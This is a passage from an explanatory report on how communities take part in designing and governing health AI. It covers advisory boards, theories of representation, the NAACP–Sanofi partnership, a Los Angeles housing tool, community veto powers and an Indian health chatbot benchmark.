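| 3 | Accountability | Report back regularly, and correct course when monitoring finds a problem |
| 4 | Transparency | Declare conflicts of interest and be clear about what the tools cannot do |
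| 5 | Codesign | Keep seeking feedback while designing and using the tools |
| 6 | Value alignment | Learn what the community values and fit the tools' goals to it |

Participants first set aside two of the ten principles, education and early engagement. Early engagement was the one principle the project could no longer meet, because the models already existed. Participants then chose six of the remaining eight, which eliminated power-sharing and empowerment, the two most directly concerned with who decides. Nothing suggests that anyone planned these results, and participants partly restored the last two principles by asking for community co-leadership under the heading of accountability. But most of the voters were professionals, and Abejirinde and colleagues do not report how the patients voted. The researchers also set the limit of six, to keep the discussion manageable.

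As far as the published account shows, the workshop did not change either model. The principles cover how to run a project, not what a model should predict or which data it should use. The workshop is more likely to have affected the dashboard, because participants gave feedback on its design that same day, but Abejirinde and colleagues do not report that feedback. The team's next step was to set up an advisory group of patients and community organisations for implementation and evaluation. CIFAR describes a further meeting of more than 40 people in February 2025. Participants may still influence how health officials use the predictions.

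### How often does this happen?

The count of 21 papers out of 10,880 comes from *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research* (Loftus, Balch and colleagues, 2024). It is less reliable than it looks, because some of its flaws make community engagement seem rarer than it is, while others make it seem more common.

Loftus and colleagues searched three medical databases for papers published up to 18 January 2023. The title or abstract had to contain "community" or "rural", a word beginning with "engage" or "involve", and either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The search returned 86 records, of which 45 were distinct papers, and the reviewers kept 21 after screening.

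A second search, without the community terms, returned 20,791 records on health AI, including duplicates. If duplicates were as common as in the smaller search, where 45 of 86 records were distinct, there were about 10,880 distinct papers (20,791 × 45/86). Dividing 21 by that estimate gives 0.2%. Nobody read the 10,880 papers to see whether they involved communities.

The review probably missed some examples because its search terms were narrow. It would not have found a paper whose abstract described "co-design with patients" unless the abstract also used those terms, or a paper that mentioned engagement only in the main text. The reviewers deliberately left out technical databases, where much design research appears. Their cutoff also came before the Canadian workshop and Google's sessions, although neither would have added a finished model to the total.

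The broad definition of involvement, however, raises the number. Loftus and colleagues define "community" as anywhere outside academic hospitals, and using data from such places was enough to qualify. Twenty of the 21 studies only used such data, which included people in a dataset without engaging them. One of them used survey answers from about 31 million social media users, and another analysed posts from the Twitter accounts of state Medicaid agencies and the insurers they work with.

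Only one study in the review involved community stakeholders in design. Its researchers built software that reads children's medical notes for signs of likely abuse, and it was right 90% of the time. It was intended for small hospitals that have no specialist child abuse team. The stakeholders were community paediatricians and county child protection staff, who knew the problem well but were professionals. If community involvement means involving patients, families or residents, the review may contain no examples.

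Loftus and colleagues did not search the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a main outlet for research on how people use computers. A newer review, *Participatory AI Considerations for Advancing Racial Health Equity* (Parker, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2025), searched it for work on participation, health, equity and AI and found 167 papers. Fourteen focused on health equity and dealt with designing health AI alongside people outside the research team, though some of the 14 could be reflections on such work rather than new studies. This proportion, about 8%, is not comparable with the 0.2%, because the 167 papers had already come from a search for participation.

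Parker and colleagues, some of whom also ran Google's workshops, found that participation typically meant helping to collect data, label it or design an application. They criticize this and argue that communities should also help to set the agenda and the policies for health AI.

Reporting standards might make the practice more common, since researchers often follow them to publish. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what to report about a medical prediction model, includes a description of the people the model is for and of known health inequalities among them. *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design* (2026) contains worked examples in which researchers consult a community advisory board when writing those descriptions. Board members may know about local inequalities that nobody has published. But the descriptions belong in the background section of an article, and a team could consult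 the board about them after finishing the model.

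## Who can speak for a community?

Advisory boards, juries and design workshops depend on a few people speaking for many. If the organisers choose the wrong people, even a well-run workshop can mislead a developer about what a community wants. Political theorists have distinguished several meanings of "representative", and a person can be representative in one sense but not in another.

### What makes someone a representative

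Most discussions of representation start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). A representative may be someone the group has authorised, as voters authorise a legislator by electing them, or someone the group can hold to account, by demanding an explanation and replacing them if the answer is poor. Pitkin thought neither was enough, because a legislator can win a fair election, face another one years later and ignore the voters in between.

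People can also represent a group by resembling it, as a panel does when it matches the population in age, sex and race. Pitkin objected that resembling a group doesn't determine what the members do for it. For her, representing people meant acting in their interests and responding to their wishes. This requires knowing the group's situation, either from living in it or from working closely with people who do.

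Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argued in her 1999 article *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that representatives should, in some circumstances, resemble the people they represent. People who have reason to distrust outsiders may talk more freely to someone who shares their experience. Shared experience also helps when an issue is too new for the group to have a settled view, because representatives must then judge for themselves what is at stake. Both circumstances are common in health AI. Mansbridge also warned that choosing representatives this way can encourage the belief that all members of a group think alike.

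### A racial group has no government

The Navajo Nation can authorise a spokesperson because it has a government. Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans have no such government, so nobody can authorise a person to speak for any of these groups as a whole. When a hospital invites "a voice from the Black community", the hospital chooses the person and can decide not to invite them again. Black patients usually have no say in either decision and may never learn the person's name.

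Someone who shares a community's race may not be able to speak for it, because race is only one of the things that affect a patient's care. All 154,000 Black residents of the Mississippi Delta live more than 25 miles from a hospital rated four or five stars, according to San Bernardino American News' *NAACP Warns AI Could Worsen Black Health Disparities* (2026), an account of a report by the civil rights organisation NAACP. A Black lawyer who lives beside a teaching hospital in Atlanta shares their race but may share few of their difficulties in getting treatment.

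Opinions also differ among Black adults. Nearly two-thirds see racial bias as a major problem in health care, but only one-third expect AI to make it worse. A spokesperson who told a developer that Black patients expect AI to worsen bias would be describing a minority view, though that view might turn out to be right.

The most realistic test of who can speak for a community is whether a person knows the group's situation, provided that the project asks for knowledge the person has. Nobody can report what Black Americans as a whole know, but anyone who has put off treatment because of its cost can describe what that is like. A project that asks about a situation can also include people of other races who share it.

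A group with many views also needs a way to settle disagreements. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that the people an AI system will affect should decide whether it does good. They reject the simpler method of adding up everyone's gains and losses, because large gains for the majority can hide serious harm to a minority. They acknowledge that their own approach must reconcile conflicting views. The same difficulty can arise inside a minority, where wealthier or urban members may outnumber the people with the most at stake.

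### Letting the community choose

A research project on malaria and bilharzia, a disease people catch from water containing infected snails, worked in four villages in uMkhanyakude, South Africa, and three wards in Gwanda, Zimbabwe. *Experiences of community members and researchers on community engagement* (Musesengwa and Chimbari, 2017) describes how each community chose representatives for its own advisory board. The researchers had started with two liaison officers, one recommended by the provincial health authority and one they picked themselves. As the boards became more active, residents said that having both boards and officers was a duplication. The boards took over communication, and the officers stayed on as advisers.

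The communities also had leaders whom residents could hold to account. One elected councillor in Gwanda was "really scared" of being blamed if the researchers did something wrong after getting permission to enter the ward, but felt better after discussing the project with other councillors. A patient adviser chosen by a developer runs no such risk, and so has less reason to check with anyone before agreeing. Residents' comments to the researchers were mostly positive, but Chimbari led the malaria project and Musesengwa was his doctoral student, so critics may have held back.

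Researchers in Uganda are testing treatments for rheumatic heart disease, in which throat infections lead to damaged heart valves. *Community-informed trial design and implementation to optimize recruitment and retention* (Alepere, Akullo and colleagues, 2026) reports that they choose the members of their advisory boards through "consultative processes". The boards combine leaders from health, education, politics, religion and civil society with people who have the disease, and the researchers aim for a balance between districts. The leaders already have links to many people, but they did not take up their positions to advise on drug trials.

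The Ugandan team's earlier consultation shows how easily the people consulted can differ from those in the trial when they live in different places. Before the first trial, staff worked with community leaders to recruit parents, teachers and others for four discussions, each with four to nine people. The discussions took place in Kampala, the capital, and opened with a talk in Luganda. The trial ran in Gulu and Lira, in the north, where most people speak other languages. The volunteers in Kampala knew what it was like to have a child at school but may have known little about getting a child to a clinic in Lira.

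### A board with a charter

The Shoklo Malaria Research Unit runs free clinics and research along the border between Thailand and Myanmar, mostly for migrants and refugees who would otherwise have little access to care. Its advisory board dates from 2009 and has a charter in four languages. In *Motivations and perceptions of community advisory boards*, Lwin, Cheah and colleagues (2014) interviewed the 12 members. Official committees in their communities had assigned some of them, perhaps because they had a travel permit or spoke several languages. Most said they had chosen to join.

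The charter set out the board's purpose, but the board did not resemble the patients. All 12 members were Karen or Kachin, although the clinics also treated Burman people. The unit's research concentrated on pregnant women and children, yet nine of the members were men. One of them, a health charity worker, said, "I try to imagine my pregnant relatives and speak on their behalf." He was trying to represent pregnant women through what he knew of them, and outsiders cannot easily tell how well he succeeded.

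Board members could still raise points that a research team might miss. One proposed malaria study carried a small risk that participants would need an emergency blood transfusion, so the researchers wanted local people to stand by as donors. The board accepted the risk but argued at length over whether the donors deserved payment for their time. It had never discussed compensating people outside a study.

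Members disagreed about what representing the community involved. Some thought they should make sure research met local needs, some wanted to protect people from harm, and some thought they should approve or reject studies. Several also saw themselves as health educators who should teach neighbours to wash their hands and sleep under bed nets, although their charter did not include this role. The man who ran the board's meetings for the research unit also conducted the interviews. Lwin and colleagues worried that members might not criticise the unit in front of him, but decided that his skill and the members' respect for him mattered more.

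### Interviews at six HIV trial sites

In *Community Consultation in HIV Prevention Research*, Morin, Maiorana and colleagues (2003) compared boards at six sites of an HIV prevention network: Los Angeles, Philadelphia, Birmingham in Alabama, Harare, Lima and Chiang Mai. They interviewed 36 board members and 31 researchers and identified two models of board. A "broad community" board speaks for the area as a whole, while a "population-specific" board speaks for the kind of people researchers hope to enrol in the trial.

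A hospital that wants advice on a sepsis alert for every inpatient could reasonably use a broad board. A developer whose model may work badly for Middle Eastern patients would learn more from a population-specific board, because a broad one might have one Middle Eastern member or none. But a population-specific board can say little about whether the hospital should spend its money on something else, because that decision affects everyone.

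Board members at the six sites saw themselves as a bridge between the researchers and the trial participants, and members on the Thai border used the same word. It suggests carrying messages both ways, which is a smaller role than making decisions for the community. Morin and colleagues concluded that boards had improved the trials by helping with trial plans, recruitment and ethical problems, and that boards worked well when they had time to develop. They based these conclusions on interviews with people involved in the boards, whom research staff at each site had helped to find.

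### Open calls and AI projects

AI researchers more often choose participants themselves. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects, in health and other fields, recruited outside participants. Researchers or AI practitioners usually did the recruiting. They found people through organisations, social media, websites, advertisements and formal events.

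Most projects recruited people who would use the system to make decisions, or people who labelled or otherwise created its data. A hospital project could recruit both without including any patients. Some teams deliberately left out a group because its members were hard to reach or less directly involved. One such team was developing a tool for health workers and left out patients.

Many projects did not document the details of how they recruited participants, so readers cannot judge whom the participants could speak for. Kim and colleagues also cite interviews in which 70% of AI practitioners reported that their samples were not inclusive. Kim and colleagues chose the 37 projects for variety, so the findings cannot show how common any practice is. They interviewed five people, all researchers, and recommend that later studies include community groups.

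People who answer an open call in effect appoint themselves to speak for their community. This can be useful when a project needs a particular kind of experience, but it becomes a problem when the organisers treat volunteers as typical. Google's workshops, for example, recruited only people who had signed up to hear about its research, so the least trusting people were probably missing.

### Drawing lots and reserving seats

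Selecting people by lot to speak for a community takes the choice away from researchers, officials and volunteers. Organisers invite people at random from a list, such as a patient register. Nobody has authorised the people selected or can vote them out. Their claim to speak for the community therefore depends on how closely they resemble it, and is weak when the group is small.

Suppose organisers pick a panel of 24 people at random from a population in which a group makes up 5%. On average, the panel will include 1.2 members of the group. Each pick has a 95% chance of being someone outside the group, so the chance that the panel includes nobody from it is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%, and the chance that it includes exactly one member is about 37%. About two in three such panels will therefore have either nobody from the group or one person who has to speak for all of it. The organisers would need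 a panel of 59 to bring the chance of missing the group below 5%. If the group made up only 1% of the population, a panel of 24 would miss it 79% of the time.

These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation, but many people decline, and members of a group that distrusts hospitals may decline more often.

Organisers can prevent this by reserving some of the panel's seats for the group and drawing the rest from everyone else. The table assumes that one-third of the group expects AI to worsen bias, the same share as among Black adults in the NAACP report.

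| Seats reserved for the group | Group's share of the 24 seats | Chance that nobody from the group is present | Chance that both of its views are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% on average | 29% | 18% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0% | 44% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0% | 67% |

A single reserved seat guarantees that the group is present and keeps the panel close to proportional, but the panel will hear only one of the group's views and may mistake it for the whole group's. With three seats, the panel is likely to hear disagreement within the group. However, 5% of the population then holds an eighth of the seats, so each member of the group is about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as someone outside it. Eight groups of this size with three seats each would fill the whole panel while making up only 40% of the population.

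This distortion matters most when the panel votes, for example on where to set the threshold for an alert. It matters much less when the organisers want to find out what could go wrong, because one person can point out a problem that the other 23 have never encountered. Organisers who want both could weight the votes to match the population, or hold a separate meeting for the group. They would still have to decide who belongs to the group, and a hospital that records patients as "other" would struggle to identify its members.

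### The NAACP and Sanofi

Unlike a volunteer at a workshop, an advocacy organisation has members, officers and a history of taking positions. The NAACP is the largest civil rights organisation in the US. Its branches elect their leaders in even-numbered years, according to its election guidance, and its national convention elects members of the board of directors under the NAACP's constitution (2025). Members can also propose and vote on resolutions. Derrick Johnson, the NAACP's president, writes that the number of proposed resolutions on AI grew exponentially over two conventions. Most Black Americans do not belong to the NAACP, but it meets the tests of authorisation and accountability better than almost any other body that claims to speak for them.

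In July 2024 the NAACP (2024) announced a "multi-million dollar" partnership with the French drug company Sanofi, whose investment would support community research and work on making AI racially inclusive. Sanofi describes itself as "AI-powered", so it has an interest in the public accepting AI in medicine.

The partnership produced a white paper, the NAACP's *Building a Healthier Future* (2025). Of the six members of its task force, four worked at the University of Texas at Austin, one worked at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and one was Sanofi's head of science policy. Their biographies do not describe any of them as a patient or an NAACP branch officer. The task force used questions from the audiences of a webinar and two conference panels, along with other conversations, as what it called a "proxy" for the issues that mattered to its wider constituency.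 But one panel was at a technology conference and the other at an annual political conference, so their audiences probably knew more about technology or policy than most Black patients do.

The partners have consulted many more people on health in general. Nearly 23,000 people in 47 states, Washington and Puerto Rico answered a survey that the NAACP (2026) published in March. It asked about housing, transport, chronic illness and whether doctors understood their patients' cultural needs, among other things. The November 2026 report on AI also draws on these answers, along with national data. The survey gives the NAACP good grounds to speak about its respondents' living conditions, but weaker grounds to speak about their views on AI.

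Tanisha Sullivan, Sanofi's head of health equity strategy, was also president of the NAACP's New England Area Conference, according to speaker biographies in the NAACP's *Building What's Next*. Since June 2024, NAACP rules have kept a branch's paid staff off any executive committee until two years after they leave the job. The same rule applies to people who receive a financial benefit from the branch. It protects a branch from people who profit from it, but does not seem to address a company that funds the national organisation.

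There is a good case that the NAACP has kept its independence. It has been open about the partnership, and the biographies list both of Sullivan's roles. The white paper criticizes Sanofi's own industry, pointing out that company-sponsored trials often fail to enrol a representative mix of patients. Its chapter on drug companies argues that community members should have real authority over AI, including the power to shut a system down. The task force also wants data rights that would give patients more power over their records, which could be expensive for companies that need those records. In a list of policy requests published in June 2026, also called *Building a Healthier Future* (2026), the NAACP asks for measures that an independent civil rights group might well have requested: regular bias audits of AI tools used in Medicare and Medicaid, a national system for reporting AI errors,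 and a right for patients to opt out of non-essential AI.

But some subjects close to Sanofi's business get less attention. The white paper's governance framework covers health systems first and leaves industry to later papers. The 2026 requests contain nothing specific about how drug companies use AI to discover medicines or recruit trial subjects, although the white paper discussed both. The NAACP asks that community institutions "influence" AI development but does not mention the power to shut a system down. It calls the list "not exhaustive", and may have started with hospitals because patients encounter AI there. Nothing in these documents shows that Sanofi asked for an omission, but outsiders cannot rule it out, and any representative with a paying partner faces the same doubt.

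The NAACP can still speak about a patient's right to know that a hospital uses AI, despite its partnership with Sanofi. Its members can vote on the issue, and Sanofi has no obvious reason to want this information kept from patients. But if a developer asked the NAACP to endorse one of Sanofi's own tools, the organisation would need a vote of its members, or a panel that Sanofi did not fund, before its approval could count as the community's.

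### Pay, training and turnover

Unpaid meetings favour people who can afford to miss work. The board members on the Thai border received 500 baht (about 17 US dollars) per meeting, the standard rate among local charities. Volunteers at the Ugandan discussions received travel costs, a small stipend and a snack. Payment makes it easier for poorer people to attend, but it also makes members depend on the researchers they are supposed to advise.

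On the Thai border, members depended on the unit for more than money. Its clinics were often the only care available, and two members valued their association with the unit partly because it might bring them better treatment there. One farmer said staff now treated him with more respect: "otherwise I am just another patient". Someone in his position may find it hard to oppose a study. A patient on a hospital's AI committee faces a milder version of the same problem, especially if the hospital is the only one nearby.

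Training makes members more useful but less typical of their community. Residents in South Africa and Zimbabwe asked for lessons on sampling and consent because they had little experience of research. On the Thai border, many members said learning was a main benefit of joining, and one had stopped treating himself and now completed his prescribed medicines. Like the AIDS activists, these people came to know more than their neighbours. A project can reduce this problem by recruiting some new members each year, so that a few still react as untrained patients would.

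But frequent turnover wastes the training. Seven of the 12 members of the Thai border board had served since it began and were in their fourth term. By then the board had discussed 28 studies, which should help members notice when a new proposal is unusual. Staggered terms would keep some experienced members while making room for new ones. This would be particularly useful for AI, because a hospital may change a model's threshold or install a new version long after the first advisers have left.

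### Do boards draw in local elites?

Critics often charge that advisory boards attract local elites, who enjoy the status and speak for themselves rather than the community. The charge has some historical support, since the researchers at Tuskegee used church leaders and landowners to recruit men for the study. The Ugandan boards consist largely of leaders, and board members on the Thai border told Lwin and colleagues that joining had raised their social standing.

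Two arguments explain why leaders get seats, but they do not justify giving leaders all the seats. The first is that residents can often hold leaders responsible. The nervous councillor in Gwanda belonged to an elite of a sort, but had to live with the voters after the researchers left. The second is that the work itself requires some advantages. A refugee without a travel permit may not be able to reach the meeting, and a member who speaks only one language cannot talk to everyone there.

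Some boards are also more mixed than this criticism suggests. The Thai border board had three farmers and a housewife alongside teachers and charity workers, and three members had only primary schooling. The Ugandan boards include people with rheumatic heart disease. But including a few ordinary patients may not change much if they defer to the officials on the board.

Residents can also check what their representatives are doing. The project in South Africa and Zimbabwe held feedback sessions twice a year where community members outside the boards could hear the results and question the researchers directly. A hospital could do the same for a sepsis alert, though it would first have to tell its patients that the alert exists.

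## How much can participants change?

Even a representative who knows a community well and is accountable to it can change little if the developer has already made the important decisions. Critics say engagement often works this way. People attend a workshop and offer comments, and the developer later cites the workshop as evidence that the community supports the product. Sloane, Moss and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020).

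### The case against participation

Many people who contribute to machine learning do so unpaid and without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues give the example of photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled images behind most image recognition software. Hospital staff also contribute when they fit a new tool into their routines and work around its faults. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask such people for consent, let them opt out and pay those who stay. By that standard, a developer that pays a few patients to attend a workshop still has obligations to the thousands whose records trained its model.

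Consultation also tends to be brief, partly because companies worry about intellectual property. Where cities require a participation workshop before they approve a building project, planners may hold one and then ignore it. Even sincere consultation loses value as a product spreads, because companies expect to sell in new places without paying for new consultations. If patients at one hospital had advised on Epic's sepsis model, their advice would have shaped care at hundreds of hospitals, most of which serve different people. Sloane and colleagues give examples of these problems, mostly from outside medicine, but do not measure how common they are.

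Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, are more hopeful about participation but worry about who controls it. They point to British officials in 1920s Africa who ruled through local chiefs, which made it look as if Africans had a share in colonial government. A company could use a community panel in the same way. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and Birhane did the research during an internship at DeepMind, so the warning comes partly from inside the industry.

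Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, analysed 56 publications and interviewed 12 people who run participatory AI projects and had written at least one of the publications. The interviewees said that their organisations' deadlines, budgets and priorities largely determined what was open to discussion. The law required some public agencies to use a risk assessment tool, so participants could influence how the agencies used it but not whether they did. Project leaders usually decided who took part, what they did and whether participants had to agree. In one project, a participant trained a model of their own preferences, and the model would then vote on their behalf indefinitely, even if they changed their mind. All 12 interviewees cared enough about participation to publish on it, so participants in other AI projects probably have no more control than participants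 in theirs.

### A housing tool in Los Angeles

Advisers with limited power can still catch errors, and sometimes researchers let them decide. The best-documented example comes from housing rather than medicine, although the tool involved predicts events such as hospital visits and deaths. Los Angeles uses a questionnaire to decide which homeless people are most vulnerable and should get scarce housing first. In 2018 an official committee on Black people experiencing homelessness called for research into whether the questionnaire treated them fairly. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* (Rice and Young, 2025) describes how researchers at the University of Southern California worked on the questionnaire from 2020 to 2023.

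The researchers set up an advisory board of 21 people, 73% of whom had been homeless, and paid members $100 for each two-hour meeting. A second group of about 15 came mainly from public agencies, funders and the university. The researchers explained the strengths and weaknesses of several outcomes the model could predict, and the two groups settled on one. Under that definition, a person counted as vulnerable if, within two years, county records showed an emergency or inpatient visit, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a diagnosis of addiction, or death.

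The community had also asked for a shorter interview, so the researchers fitted a model that dropped questions that added little to the prediction, leaving nine. The groups rejected this version because it covered drug use and mental health poorly or not at all. The researchers then refitted the model on 1,000 random resamples of the data and showed the groups every question that had contributed at least once. The final version had 19 questions. On data held back for final testing, it was 11% more accurate than the nine-question version. The rate of wrongly rating vulnerable people as not vulnerable fell from 5.9% to 0.7% for Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% for Latino clients.

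Adding almost any ten questions would probably have produced some of this improvement, since models usually predict better with more information. The groups contributed the judgement that the missing subjects mattered more than the short interview they had asked for. The results also depend on the outcome they chose. A sick person who avoids hospitals may not appear in county records, so the model can underestimate their need for care, much as the cost-based software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did for Black patients.

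Board members also suspected that Black clients, women, and gay and transgender clients were hiding drug use, imprisonment and abuse because they distrusted the interview. The existing data could hardly have revealed this. Members rewrote the questions, voted on the wording and acted out interviews to test it. Los Angeles has since moved to adopt the new version, but Rice and Young had no results yet on who gets housing under it.

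The two groups met about 24 times in three years, which is a lot to ask of people in difficulty. *Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) found that giving Black older adults in subsidised housing more say also gave them more to do. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees thought full participation was "an absurd argument", because a person who joined in every decision would have no time for the rest of their life. Communities may therefore do better to take part only in the few decisions that matter most to them.

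### What participants could decide at each step

Deciding whether to build a model at all has the widest consequences. In 2017 tribal leaders working with the Johns Hopkins Center for Indigenous Health wanted help identifying people at risk of suicide in remote areas, where clinical teams struggled to reach them. The resulting project, Native-RISE, used ten years of local data, and a community advisory board helped oversee it. According to *AI-Y*, the retrained model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 for standard practice. The Alaska Tribal Health System is at an earlier stage. *Community-engaged artificial intelligence* sets out a plan for Alaska Native people to help design a model for medical evacuations by air.

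Autistic people had no such role in the screening model described in *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Jaiswal and Washington, 2024). The model was trained on 3.1 million posts by 17,323 users who identified themselves as autistic. Autistic people had popularised the hashtag in the title so that they could speak for themselves instead of through their parents. A university ethics board approved the study, but nobody asked the users for consent.

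Once a project goes ahead, participants can help to choose what the model predicts and which records it learns from, or refuse to supply data. Birhane and colleagues report that Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, then kept the recordings from companies so that Māori people would build any resulting technology and be the first to benefit. A network of more than 400 volunteers who built translation data for African languages voted on its own agendas but published its work, so companies with more computing power could profit from the data without helping the volunteers. Neither project concerned health, but a patient group that collects its own data would face the same choice about whether to share it.

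Patients can also help to decide which errors matter more, and they do not need to understand machine learning to do it. Suppose they judge a missed case of sepsis to be *k* times as bad as a false alarm. For a patient whose chance of sepsis is *p*, an alert turns out to be a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, and silence means a missed case with probability *p*. An alert is worthwhile when

*k* × *p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

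If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should alert staff whenever the chance of sepsis exceeds 5%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. In Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the second version of Epic's model, the threshold that caught 60% of cases produced roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one, depending on the site. Patients could say whether they accept that ratio. This calculation assumes that the score is an accurate probability and that staff act on every alert. Nurses who see too many false alarms may start to ignore alerts, so a patient panel would also need to hear from nurses.

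Once deployed, the same tool can raise different issues in different hospitals. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) imagine two hospitals using AI to help read scans. At a large teaching hospital, it gives specialists a second opinion. At a hospital that mostly treats uninsured people, it supports general radiologists who have no specialist nearby, and patients may worry more about paying for follow-up scans. Participants at either hospital could also agree in advance on when the hospital should switch the tool off, such as when its accuracy falls for one group.

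Early decisions matter most because later ones depend on them. A hospital can change a threshold in an afternoon, but changing the prediction target requires new training labels, a new model and another round of validation. Adjusting the threshold also can't correct a poorly chosen target. If a hospital lowered the threshold on software that predicts health care costs, more patients would get extra help, but Black patients would still rank below white patients who were no sicker. By the time a hospital is choosing a threshold, the developer has also spent money and made promises, so participants who object to the target are asking for an expensive change.

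Bielick and colleagues nevertheless accept that engagement can start late in exploratory research, such as when a team is testing whether an algorithm works at all on existing data. They insist only that researchers ask the community before deployment, "We can build this, but should we?" The concession is reasonable because most experimental models never reach a patient, but asking the question means little unless the researchers are prepared to abandon the model.

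### Giving communities the final say

Bielick and colleagues want community members to have authority over how hospitals evaluate AI, including the criteria, the measures of success and the decision to deploy. For example, they suggest that advisory boards could veto updates to a model after reviewing how well it serves different groups. This would put communities at the "empower" end of the participation scale. They admit that this is an aspiration, but argue that informed consent was one too until regulators required it. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* (2026) goes further and proposes giving communities enforceable power to block a health AI system or demand its retraining.

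Giving participants authority over evaluation does little if hospitals don't evaluate their models. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, in which 61% checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% checked for bias. Hospitals in poor and rural areas made these checks less often. A board at one of those hospitals could have the power to veto a model but lack the data to use that power well.

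A veto also makes it more important who holds it. A tribal government that blocks a model answers to its citizens, but a board chosen by a hospital could deny other patients a useful tool without answering to anyone. This may be why, in Bielick and colleagues' example of the two hospitals, only the one serving uninsured patients gets a community board with a veto, to use if the AI harms care or access, while the teaching hospital gets an advisory board. Birhane and colleagues add that panels convened by private bodies cannot replace democratic government, which suggests that legislatures should settle the largest issues, such as whether companies may train models on public health records.

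Clear cases of patients stopping a health AI project are hard to find. The closest large-scale case is Foresight, a model trained on the de-identified NHS records of 57 million people in England to predict their future health. It was paused in June 2025 after a joint committee of two doctors' organisations objected, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). The committee said nobody had told it that researchers were using family doctors' data, collected for Covid-19 research, to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. NHS England agreed to a pause while its data protection officer reviewed the project, and its *Foresight AI case study* still lists the project as paused. But doctors won this pause,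 and because family doctors are responsible for the records in their care, they had much more leverage than a patient panel would have had.

In July 2024, five months after publishing their autism model, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) explained in an *Addendum* that they had chosen to delete the data and the models because the users had not consented. They warned that insurers, universities or governments could misuse such a model, and urged other researchers to pause similar work and survey autistic people first. They do not report that any autistic person asked for the deletion. In *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data* (2024), the same team argues that a community should consent to a model being built, separately from each person's consent to the use of their data.

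Public protest has worked elsewhere in autism research. The Transmitter's *Backlash from autistic community pauses research, exposes communication gaps* describes two non-AI studies whose researchers apologised and agreed to talk after autistic people objected. But people can protest only if they find out about a study, and patients often do not know that a hospital uses AI.

### Models built for everyone

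A general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from the writing of so many people that its developer has no particular community to ask. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main ways developers seek outside views. They pay workers to choose the better of two answers, ask the public to suggest and vote on rules, and recruit experts to look for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for its chatbot. It kept the principles with wide agreement and dropped more divisive ones, such as those on whether the model should put individual or collective good first. In all these methods, the company decides what to do with the results.

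Suresh and colleagues believe that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can directly shape a general-purpose model. One reason is that companies have little incentive to share control, since outside partners may criticise them in public and the companies deny liability for how people use their products. The other is that people know most about their own circumstances, while a general-purpose model has no particular setting, whoever owns it. A teacher can say a great deal about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect over clarity everywhere.

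They therefore propose three layers, named after parts of a floor. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" consists of data, adapted models, tests and rules shared across a field such as health care. Non-profit groups, unions or local governments could own this layer. The "surface" is a particular tool in a particular place.

One example is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the doctor's notes. It may misunderstand some accents and dialects, and a single clinic is unlikely to have enough recordings to find out whether it does. In the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and test it for problems that each community considers serious. An organisation in a mainly Black area might focus on maternal health and ask Black midwives what to check. Each clinic would then discuss with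 its patients whether to use the software, and patients could still refuse to have it at their appointments.

The example is hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed it with an expert in the field. The arrangement would let people advise on subjects they know and save small clinics from repeating one another's work. But someone would have to pay for the subfloor, and an adapted model would have many of the general model's faults. The company that owns the general model could also replace it, and the patient organisations would then have to rerun their tests.

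### Testing health chatbots

Between June and August 2025, researchers from Microsoft, the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and the data company Karya ran a project in India to build a benchmark for health chatbots. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how they interviewed five civil-society groups that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots, about what people ask and what makes an answer useful. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions, such as whether papaya leaves help with dengue fever and how to control diabetes without medicine.

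Three general models answered the questions, and 23 native speakers rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers also had two AI models rate the answers, because automatic rating is much cheaper. The AI ratings correlated only weakly with the human ones, at about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two AI raters' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other. Some of the gap between the human and AI ratings may be noise, since people's scores varied much more. But the gap affected the result when raters compared answers side by side, where people preferred the Chinese model Qwen3 and GPT-4o, one of the AI raters, preferred the Indian model Sarvam-M.

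The speakers were not typical of the people the civil-society groups serve. Those who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They also judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a fluent but medically wrong answer could score well. Karya paid them 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each rating, but the civil-society groups, whose advice shaped the whole test, received nothing. Sloane and colleagues object to this kind of unpaid work, which occurred here even though the project was designed around communities.

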